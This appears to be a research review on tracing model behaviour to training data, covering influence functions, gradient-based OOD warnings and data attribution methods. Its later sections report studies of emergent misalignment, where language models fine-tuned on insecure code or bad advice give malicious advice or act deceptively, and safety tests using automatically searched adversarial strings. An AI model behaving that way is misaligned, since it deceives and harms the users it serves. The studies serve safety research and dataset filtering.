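Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn only from similarity, so nothing guarantees that they will extrapolate. They are right that there is no guarantee, but the successful networks also learned through gradient updates, so a sum over the training examples describes them as well as it describes the others. We therefore can't determine from such a sum alone whether a network has found the rule.

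Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to work out from the kernel how a network separated two classes, even in a case small enough to compute. The network was given a row of 64 positions containing two ones and had to decide whether the middle of the row lay between them. It learned from 1,024 examples and then got all 2,016 possible rows right. The examples whose gradients were most similar to an input's were those with exactly one of their two ones in the same position as one of the input's.

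Guo and colleagues examined the gradients of digit classifiers. In a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4, the gradients for those digits formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, while the gradients for 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. They also took a network trained on all ten handwritten digits and tested it on ten printed images of each digit. It recognised 6, 7 and 9 poorly and the other digits relatively well. Accuracy tended to be higher where the gradients of the printed and handwritten digits were more alike. This is weak evidence because there were only ten images per digit, but it suggests that gradient similarity may sometimes be related to errors as well as to unfamiliarity.

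### Gradient similarity as a warning

We can't tell from the jug model's gradients that its prediction for 10 litres is unreliable, because the model has only one weight and so all its gradients lie along the same line. If we add a second unit, the model becomes f(x) = wx + v·ReLU(x − 2), with v starting at zero. Setting v to −1 would now give the right answer for every amount. But the second unit is inactive for both training examples, so training never changes v and the model still predicts 10 for 10 litres.

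This time, the new input's gradient, (10, 8), points in a different direction from the training examples' gradients, (1, 0) and (2, 0). Its component in their direction has length 10, which is 78% of its total length of 12.8. For an input of 1.5, the figure is 100%. A low figure indicates that the prediction depends on weights that the training data never adjusted.

Guo and colleagues found the same effect in a network of six ReLU units trained on the line y = 2x + 1 for inputs from 0 to 1.98. When one unit became active only for inputs above 2, training never adjusted it, and the error on new inputs stayed higher than when all the units became active within the training range.

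The direction of the gradient is more useful here than the raw size of the kernel. Bell and colleagues used their kernel to estimate the uncertainty of predictions in the three-class problem. In most directions, the estimated uncertainty fell as inputs moved away from the training data, but it would have to rise to serve as a warning.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) introduces an OOD detector that measures the direction of an input's gradient. It relies on the tendency of inputs from the same class to have similar gradients in well-trained classifiers. The method averages the gradients of each class's training images and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. For a new image, it subtracts the overall average from the gradient and calculates what share of the remaining length lies in those directions. A low share triggers a warning. The method uses only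 the finished network, and by default only the gradients for the last hidden layer's weights, so it avoids the computation needed to follow the whole training path.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. "Pretrained" means the network had first learned from a much larger image collection.

| Basis of the warning | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, trained directly |
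|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 69.0% | 88.1% | 75.7% |
| Distance to near training examples | 32.8% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Main directions of hidden-layer values, after a kernel transformation | 23.1% | 56.1% | 60.1% |
| DICE, which ignores less important weights | 28.3% | 84.4% | 29.4% |
| GradPCA | 27.9% | 66.2% | 36.6% |

GradPCA had the highest average AUC across six combinations of network and dataset and was more consistent than the other methods, though it was not the best in any column. Consistency is valuable because engineers rarely know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image will arrive. In its worst case here, however, GradPCA missed two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. If a tenth of incoming images were unfamiliar, more than half of its warnings in that case would be false alarms. It is therefore better used as one of several checks than as the only safeguard.

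Seleznova and colleagues also prove that an input must be out-of-distribution if part of its gradient lies outside all the directions that familiar data can produce. An input that passes this test may still be out-of-distribution. If familiar gradients already cover every available direction, as in the one-weight jug model, the test can't flag any input. In practice, engineers also have to estimate the familiar directions from a limited sample, which weakens the guarantee.

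As with SimplEx's residual, a prediction that triggers a warning can still be right. If the jug held ten litres, the gradient for 10 litres would be just as unusual, but the answer would be correct. GradPCA keeps only one average gradient per class, so it can't identify individual training examples that might help a user tell whether the prediction is right.

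## Can we find the training examples that caused an error?

An exact sum over the training examples can give an example a large share of a prediction even if training without it would have given the same prediction, as with the 80% share for (2, 2) in the jug model. A stricter test of cause is to leave an example out, train again and see whether the output changes. Doing this for every example takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result instead. The estimates are accurate for small, simple models and less reliable for deep networks. In some large models, there may be no single example responsible for an error.

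### Removing an example without retraining

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts the influence function, a classic technique from statistics, to estimate how removing one training example would affect a model. It extrapolates from the effect of slightly changing the example's weight to the effect of removing it entirely.

Suppose a model has to predict a single number and its training examples are 1, 2 and 9. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4. Without the 9, the mean would be 1.5, a change of −2.5.

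To estimate this change, we add a small extra weight ε to the 9. Each example starts with a weight of 1/3, so ε = −1/3 removes the 9. The best prediction is now (4 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), which changes at a rate of 5 when ε is zero. A straight line with that slope gives an estimated change of −1/3 × 5, or about −1.67.

The estimate is too small because the slope gets steeper as the 9 loses weight. The total weight of the data falls, so each further reduction moves the prediction more, and the slope rises from 5 to 11.25 by the time the 9 is gone. With n examples, the true change in a mean is n/(n − 1) times the estimate. That is 1.5 times here, but with 1,000 examples the two would differ by only 0.1%. The estimates for removing the 1 and the 2 are also two-thirds of the true changes, so the method ranks the three examples correctly even though it underestimates each change.

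The same reasoning works for a model with many weights:

1. At the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is zero, which means that the examples' pulls on the weights balance.
2. Extra weight ε on example z adds ε·∇L(z) to the gradient.
3. The weights move until the curvature of the loss cancels this addition. The movement is −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z), where H, the Hessian, records how each part of the gradient changes as each weight moves.
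4. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the estimated effect on that loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The factor ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which is large if the model fits the example badly. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights. The change is large when few other examples constrain the weights in that direction, as with a rare case that the network has had to memorise. The factor ∇L(test) measures how much the change affects the loss on the test example. If the result is negative, removing the training example would lower the test loss, so the training example is harmful.

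For the mean, the gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, which again gives a movement of −1.67. If the correct answer for a test example is 2, the gradient of its loss is 4 − 2 = 2, and the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the loss by −3.33. This is impossible, because the loss is 2 and can't be negative. Removing the 9 actually changes the loss by −1.875, so the formula correctly identifies the 9 as harmful but exaggerates the benefit of removing it.

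In the jug model, the formula gives zero for both examples because the model fits them perfectly, so their gradients are zero. This matches the result of actually removing examples, but not the 80% share.

Influential examples can also differ from nearest neighbours. Koh and Liang trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With the full formula, many 7s were harmful because they differed greatly from the test image by the model's measure and made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

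A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to store and invert. Koh and Liang avoided this by directly approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient. They calculated this product once per test example and compared it with the gradient of each training example.

They checked the method on a linear classifier for all ten digits. For one misclassified image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and removed them one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

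### Do the estimates work for deep networks?

The derivation assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss. Deep networks usually have many minima, and engineers often stop training before reaching any of them.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested what happens when these assumptions fail. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They removed these training images one at a time, each time training the finished network briefly without the removed image and recording the change in the test image's loss. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes, which is 1 if the images rank in the same order on both and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. All the networks used weight decay.

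| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The results also depended on the test image. For an image with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.09. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues tried two test images, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both.

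But the ImageNet retraining was itself a poor standard. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million photographs.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspect that this way of checking partly caused the poor results. They repeated one of the small experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They also saw sharp jumps in the loss during retraining, a sign that a network had left its original minimum. In their larger networks, however, the estimates matched retraining poorly.

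Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts. Two are errors in the calculation: following a straight line instead of the true curve, and approximating H⁻¹. These were small. Three larger parts arise because the formula and retraining measure different things:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum, whereas the formula describes small movements around the existing one.
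- In practice, researchers add a constant to the curvature so that they can invert it. This is called damping, and it acts as a penalty on moving the weights. Adding 1 to the curvature in the example of the mean would halve the estimate to −0.83.
- If training stopped early, continuing it changes the network even when no example is missing.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate. It is the effect of raising the finished network's loss on one example while keeping the weights and the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The table shows the rank correlation of the influence estimates with this quantity and with the results of two kinds of retraining, for networks that classify MNIST digits.

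| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished network | Raising the loss on one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These correlations with retraining are lower than those Basu and colleagues found, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones. Most random examples have very little effect, so their ranking by effect is hard to predict.

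Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of removing training examples and retraining. That defence is convincing for tasks such as finding mislabelled images, where an engineer can inspect the highest-ranked images. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the error would not have happened without those images, which someone would still have to establish by removing them and retraining the model.

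### The same data can produce different models

Even retraining a network once without a particular example may not show whether that example caused an error, because random starting weights and a random order of examples can change the network's answer when the data stay the same. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the change in the distribution of outputs over many training runs when that example is removed. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores similarly compare average results from thousands of networks.

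This definition explains why tests of single removals are so noisy. Suppose the loss on a test image has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing a training image shifts the average by 0.001. Measuring that shift with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it. If the image shifted the average by 0.1, eight runs of each kind would be enough. Even good estimates can therefore correlate poorly with retraining if the experiment used too few runs.

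Looking only at the average prediction across training runs can also miss an example that keeps the predictions stable. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average less but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can approximate the change in the distribution, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. The proof requires the training steps to shrink and the weights to settle near a minimum. In a small test, the correlation between influence estimates and a direct calculation through the training run rose to about 90% as training continued.

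### Other ways to estimate influence

TracIn does not use the Hessian. It measures how far the gradients of a training example and a test example point in the same direction at several training checkpoints, then adds up the results. This total is close to the sum over the training path that Domingos derived. Both have the same weakness as tests of cause, because they describe how training went, which can differ from how it would have gone with other data.

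Datamodels, described in the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), rely on retraining instead of gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for one test example. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output based on which training examples were in the subset. Each training example's coefficient is its estimated influence.

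TRAK treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights. It shrinks the gradients by random projection, which replaces each long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations of those numbers, and averages its estimates over a few models. According to the review, these estimates are comparable in quality to those of datamodels and take much less computation.

Even the methods that use less computation need a lot of it to produce stable scores. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) calculated TracIn scores for a GPT-2 language model by combining six saved versions of the model from each of ten training runs, and shrank each gradient to 16,384 numbers.

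Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the linear datamodelling score. They choose random subsets of the training data and use the method to predict the output of a model trained on each one. They then train those models, usually several per subset to reduce noise, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Removing many examples at once changes the output more than removing one, which makes the test less noisy. But a method can score well by predicting the combined effect of thousands of examples and still be wrong about whether a particular example caused an error.

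*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that TRAK can badly misestimate the size of a training example's influence and still reliably separate examples with a large influence from those with almost none. That separation matters more than the size to an engineer who needs a list of images to check.

The most accurate of these methods is MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It fixes all the random choices in a training run and calculates how a small change in the weight of each example would alter the final output, following the effect through every training step. The result, called a metagradient, can be used to predict how removing any subset of the training examples would affect that output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that these predictions are nearly perfect and that computing a metagradient takes about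 as much computation as the training run itself.

MAGIC is well suited to diagnosis because it predicts how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data, whereas datamodels describe the average behaviour of many models. But MAGIC's standard form handles one test output at a time, so investigating 100 errors would take roughly as much compute as 100 training runs. It also requires access to the full training process, which a company using someone else's model won't have.

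The choice of method can affect who or what is blamed for an error. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete explanation, and that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim.

### Do influential sentences contain the relevant evidence?

Retraining a large language model to check the estimates is usually too expensive, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues were able to retrain because they used smaller, GPT-2-type models, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

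The researchers removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun, from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. For their main test, they kept only the cases that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference there. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences from the full training data.

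To isolate the property, they used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They scored each training sentence by subtracting its influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property, for the best of three influence methods on the largest models.

| What the model had to learn | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
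|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, from openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 26% |

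For facts, a sentence counted only if it mentioned both names. Such sentences are a tiny fraction of the five million or more searched, so even 26% is far better than chance. However, a simple keyword search found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision and equalled the best influence method for word order in questions, but it did worse on the other properties.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate 2026 experiment on 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing influential sentences that were indirectly related to a pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This is better evidence that such sentences affect what a model learns than their apparent relevance alone.

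Some results look more like faults in the method. Among the top ten sentences for facts from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, and most of these are also counted in the other two groups because they mentioned a correct name. The researchers attribute the fragments to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

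Removing the supporting sentences from the training data lowered accuracy on the facts in Wikipedia by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. If a model still gets a fact right without the sentences that state it, those sentences can't be the only cause of its answer. In some cases removal even helped, because a model trained without the word "Warsaw" could no longer give it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

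The experiment used one training run per model and traced correct answers, not errors, but it suggests a way to diagnose errors. Comparing the right and wrong versions was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words that need a negative. An engineer investigating an error often knows the right answer and so can make the same comparison.

### When no single example matters

In image generators, removing any one training example may make no noticeable difference. Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who call this effect attribution decay, published their experiments in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026). MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the experiments.

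Dai and Gifford built diffusion models out of many components, each trained on a different part of the data. To find out what a model would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every component trained on it. This removes the image's influence exactly, without retraining. They repeated this for every other training image and measured the distance between the original output and the most different alternative. This distance, the counterfactual radius, is the most that removing any one image could change the output.

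They trained 24 such models on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. If the radius were proportional to one divided by the square root of the number of images, for example, it would be 25 times smaller with 160,000 images than with 256.

Removing larger units, such as all of one artist's work, often made little difference either. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows an output of a model trained on the work of 744 artists, next to the versions it would have produced without each artist's work. Dai explains that a model could still produce something like a famous painting without being trained on it, because parodies and other traces of it may remain in the data.

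Some decay is to be expected, because each removal is a smaller part of a larger training set. If the training set in the example of the mean had 1,000 numbers averaging 4, removing a 9 would change the average by 0.005 instead of 2.5. But MIT reports that the decay persisted when Dai and Gifford removed a fixed fraction of the data, so this isn't the only cause.

A model made of many components might also depend less on any single image than an ordinary generator does. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, and the decay appeared there too. The design is therefore unlikely to explain the decay, though some uncertainty remains about large ordinary models. The experiments didn't cover language models or classifiers, and Feldman and Zhang found many cases in which one memorised image strongly affected a classifier's answer.

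Training examples can matter together even if none matters alone, so Gifford goes too far in arguing that such outputs have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data. In the jug model, removing either example leaves the prediction for 1.5 litres at 1.5, but removing both leaves an untrained model that predicts zero. An influence function gives each example an influence of zero, so it wrongly predicts that removing both would change nothing.

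Datamodels can detect shared responsibility of this kind, because some of the models they are fitted to were trained without either example. Suppose each jug example has an even chance of being in a subset. The prediction is 1.5 litres if the subset contains at least one of them and zero if it contains neither, so the fitted coefficient is 0.75 for each example. With ten interchangeable examples, though, each coefficient would be only about 0.003, because a random subset almost always contains at least one of the other nine.

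When no single example matters, we can still test whether a kind of example does. A pneumonia network's reliance on the hospital as a clue can't be traced to one X-ray, but training on a set in which pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals shows whether the imbalance caused it. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed whole groups of sentences. A set of 1,000 examples has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, too many to test, so someone needs a hypothesis about what the harmful examples have in common. A list of influential examples can suggest one, even if removing any single example on it would change nothing.

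### After the error, not before it

The most reliable way to trace a single error is to shortlist training examples by influence score, inspect them, remove the suspects and retrain, preferably several times. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) compares methods with a similar test. It takes one misclassified example, removes the training examples that each method ranks as most harmful, and measures how far the loss falls after retraining.

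These methods are less useful for warning that a new answer may be wrong. The usual formula measures a training example's effect on the loss, which requires the correct answer, and nobody knows that when a new input arrives. An engineer could instead calculate the example's influence on the network's own answer, but a list of the examples that support an answer doesn't show whether it is right.

Forecasting new errors is even harder, because influence is measured for a particular input and output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model so far need not be the best ones to train it on next. MAGIC can forecast how deleting all the images from one camera would change a known error, but a carmaker that wants to predict its pedestrian detector's mistakes on its first night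 drive doesn't yet have an error to analyze.

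## Do training examples explain unexpected behaviour in large language models?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general, even on subjects the examples never mention. This is called emergent misalignment. Someone who looks at a mislabelled digit can usually see how it caused an error, but the link between examples and behaviour is much harder to see here. Emergent misalignment is still a good test of attribution, because the fine-tuning sets contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can remove some of them and retrain the model many times.

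### From insecure code to harmful advice

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues first found the effect. Betley's team fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws, although the user had not asked for insecure code. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively when asked questions unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose.

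So flawed code alone doesn't cause the effect, which also depends on the request the code answers. A search for similar training examples would reveal little of this. For a question about a marriage, it could return only programming tasks, because the fine-tuning set contains nothing else.

### Which bad advice matters most?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether some bad examples cause more misalignment than others. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Some were requests for practical help, such as how to put out burning oil, while others were further from the training data, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted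 answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. Such answers were rare before fine-tuning and made up about 45% of the total afterwards.

To find the training examples responsible, Paulo and colleagues calculated a gradient for the misaligned behaviour and compared it with the gradient of each training example. They weighted each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. If two answers score 1 and 7, the average is 4, so their weights are −3 and +3. Because the weights have opposite signs, whatever the two answers have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

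The researchers ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them (1,180), and retrained the model 12 times, using four sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. They did the same with rankings from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard rated all the bad advice as harmful, so they ranked the examples by the probabilities behind its ratings.

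| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores therefore identified real differences between examples that all looked harmful. They were also informative in the middle of the ranking, since misalignment generally rose with influence when Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

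However, the most influential examples were not necessary for the behaviour. A model trained without 1,180 of them still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. But a few examples could be enough to cause it. Training on a selected 5% of the data, or 295 examples, led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the amount of training constant, the top 1%, or 59 examples, produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did. As in the jug model, many examples can have the same effect, so removing some changes little.

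The least influential examples seem to dilute the effect of the others, which would explain why removing them made the model worse. Part of the difference may reflect how well each model learned to give bad career advice. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the data gave such advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all the data.

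WildGuard did better when the data included good advice. In a set of half good and half bad advice, it separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet removing the most influential fifth reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful, even though WildGuard's fifth contained more bad advice. A content filter is therefore a reasonable way to remove bad examples from a mixed dataset, but less useful for finding which bad examples matter most.

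### A list of examples without a reason

The ten most influential examples are mostly absurd. One advises a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another suggests that someone returning to work after three years claim to have been an undercover intelligence agent. The least influential examples are more ordinary. One recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

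Paulo and colleagues tested whether wilder advice causes more misalignment, as these lists might suggest. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, confidence, subtlety, potential harm and the vulnerability of the user. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. Wilder advice is therefore at best an incomplete explanation, and the researchers found no convincing account of why certain examples matter more.

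Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to supply such reasons with a simpler model that people can read, a formula that uses 75 labelled internal features to predict a language model's tendency to refuse a request. They calculated how training on each of 200 examples would change the formula. Individual examples often affected several features at once, and some mainly affected features that nobody intended them to change. Retraining without those examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

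However, the reasons are only as good as the formula. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula's predictions of whether the model would refuse were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome.

### The responsible examples differ between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All became misaligned, and each was less misaligned when trained without the most influential fifth of its data than when trained without the least influential fifth. But the examples in these fifths often differed between models.

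For bad advice about cars, the influence rankings of most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two copies of the same model trained with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the difference between models. Rankings were not clearly more similar within a model family than across families. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

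An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it. A company that has listed the dangerous examples for one model may have to repeat the analysis whenever it changes models.

### Working back from harmful answers

The bad career advice resembles some of the harmful answers it causes, but insecure code, which Reddy and colleagues studied, has nothing visible in common with them. They took the 6,000 insecure examples from the original experiment and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They also took two models that others had fine-tuned on the insecure code, one Qwen and one Mistral, and collected clearly misaligned answers from each to questions unrelated to programming.

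Each code example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the misaligned answers. The table shows the AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones.

| Model used to compute the gradients | With its own family's harmful answers | With the other family's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral before fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Mistral after fine-tuning | 0.865 | 0.832 |
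| Qwen before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Qwen after fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.247 |

Scores from the fine-tuned Mistral model linked the insecure code to the harmful answers quite well. Scores from the fine-tuned Qwen model did so only slightly better than chance for Qwen's own answers, and for Mistral's answers they were usually higher for secure code. An engineer who used another model's answers to filter training data could therefore remove the safe examples and keep the dangerous ones.

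Fine-tuning may also have affected the scores in a way unrelated to misalignment. The models had trained on the insecure code but not the secure code, and this alone could make the two sets of gradients differ. Repeating the comparison with harmless answers from the same models would help separate the two causes. Reddy and colleagues didn't remove code examples and retrain in this experiment, so the evidence that particular examples caused the harmful answers is weaker than in the study of bad advice.

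Like other influence methods, both approaches can be used only after someone has observed the bad outputs. Before fine-tuning, the code scores were close to chance, so nobody could have used them to tell that the dataset was dangerous.

Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores calculated from bad outputs on half of their 44 questions worked about as well on the full set as scores calculated from all 44. An engineer who has noticed some harmful answers can therefore use those answers to reduce others.

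For a well-known kind of harm, engineers can use bad outputs from other sources. Reddy and colleagues took 43,469 unsafe answers from a public dataset and compared their gradients with those of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset. They removed the fifth of Tulu 3 most similar to the unsafe answers, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. To test the models' safety, they added strings of characters to harmful requests, using an automatic search to choose strings that would make the model comply.

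| Model | Successful attacks, all data | After removal by a language-model judge | After removal by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The method needed no harmful answers from the models it protected, and it worked across three model families even though all the gradients came from a single small Qwen model. Removing more data did not always help. With 40% of the examples removed, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 39% of the time, slightly more often than with the full dataset.

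The removed examples did not look dangerous. They more often contained, for instance, failed attempts to run Python code or arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive, because they did not test whether removing only those kinds of example makes a model safer.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of harmful behaviour depends on how the original model represents the inputs. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured the distance between its latent representation of each new prompt and its average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

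They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, with 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data generally got worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that got bad answers even without fine-tuning.

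Further support comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues rewrote fine-tuning examples to present the same bad content as either advice or computer code. The test questions resembled requests for advice, so the code versions would be expected to affect the answers less. The change of format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

These results make the behaviour less surprising but only partly predictable. The distance can help predict which prompts a fine-tuned model is more likely to answer badly, but not whether fine-tuning will make the model misaligned at all, because it depends only on the prompts. A dataset that pairs medical questions with bad answers would give the same distances as one that pairs the same questions with good answers, yet Paulo and colleagues note that harmless versions of such datasets don't cause comparable misalignment.

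The correlation also describes groups of prompts, not single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts at a time, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is random, a correlation of −0.73 between averages of 20 corresponds to about −0.23 between single prompts. Li and colleagues also reported the best layer for each combination, which they could choose only after seeing the answers, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

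Distance was almost useless for predicting the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random token to a question, or rephrasing it, could change the fine-tuned model's answers considerably. In six tests, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. A more detailed method, based on the direction in latent space that best predicted harmful answers, reached correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But Li and colleagues had to fit that direction to answers from the misaligned model, so this method also works only after the model has produced bad outputs.

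Before fine-tuning a model, an engineer could still use distance to decide which prompts to test most thoroughly afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes a model on financial advice, for example, might first test other open-ended requests for advice. Using distance this way would make the testing more efficient, but wouldn't replace it.

### Looking for causes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and a reward determines which of them become more likely. Finding the examples responsible for a behaviour is harder here because they are temporary outputs of a model that keeps changing. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause and released the tests as BehaviorTrace.

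Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association from ten ordinary examples. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Nautiyal gave a bonus reward to some of the answers containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should identify those rewarded answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining without them reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

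Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradient, without any reference to "QZXBT", matched or beat the best of several standard methods in two of the three training runs. This ranking found the rewarded answers 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance, compared with 4.1 to 4.9 times for the standard methods.

For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all four receive the same reward, none is above average and the group doesn't change the weights, but if only one receives the bonus, the group changes them substantially. A large gradient therefore shows that the answers in a step received different rewards, but not what the model learned from them.

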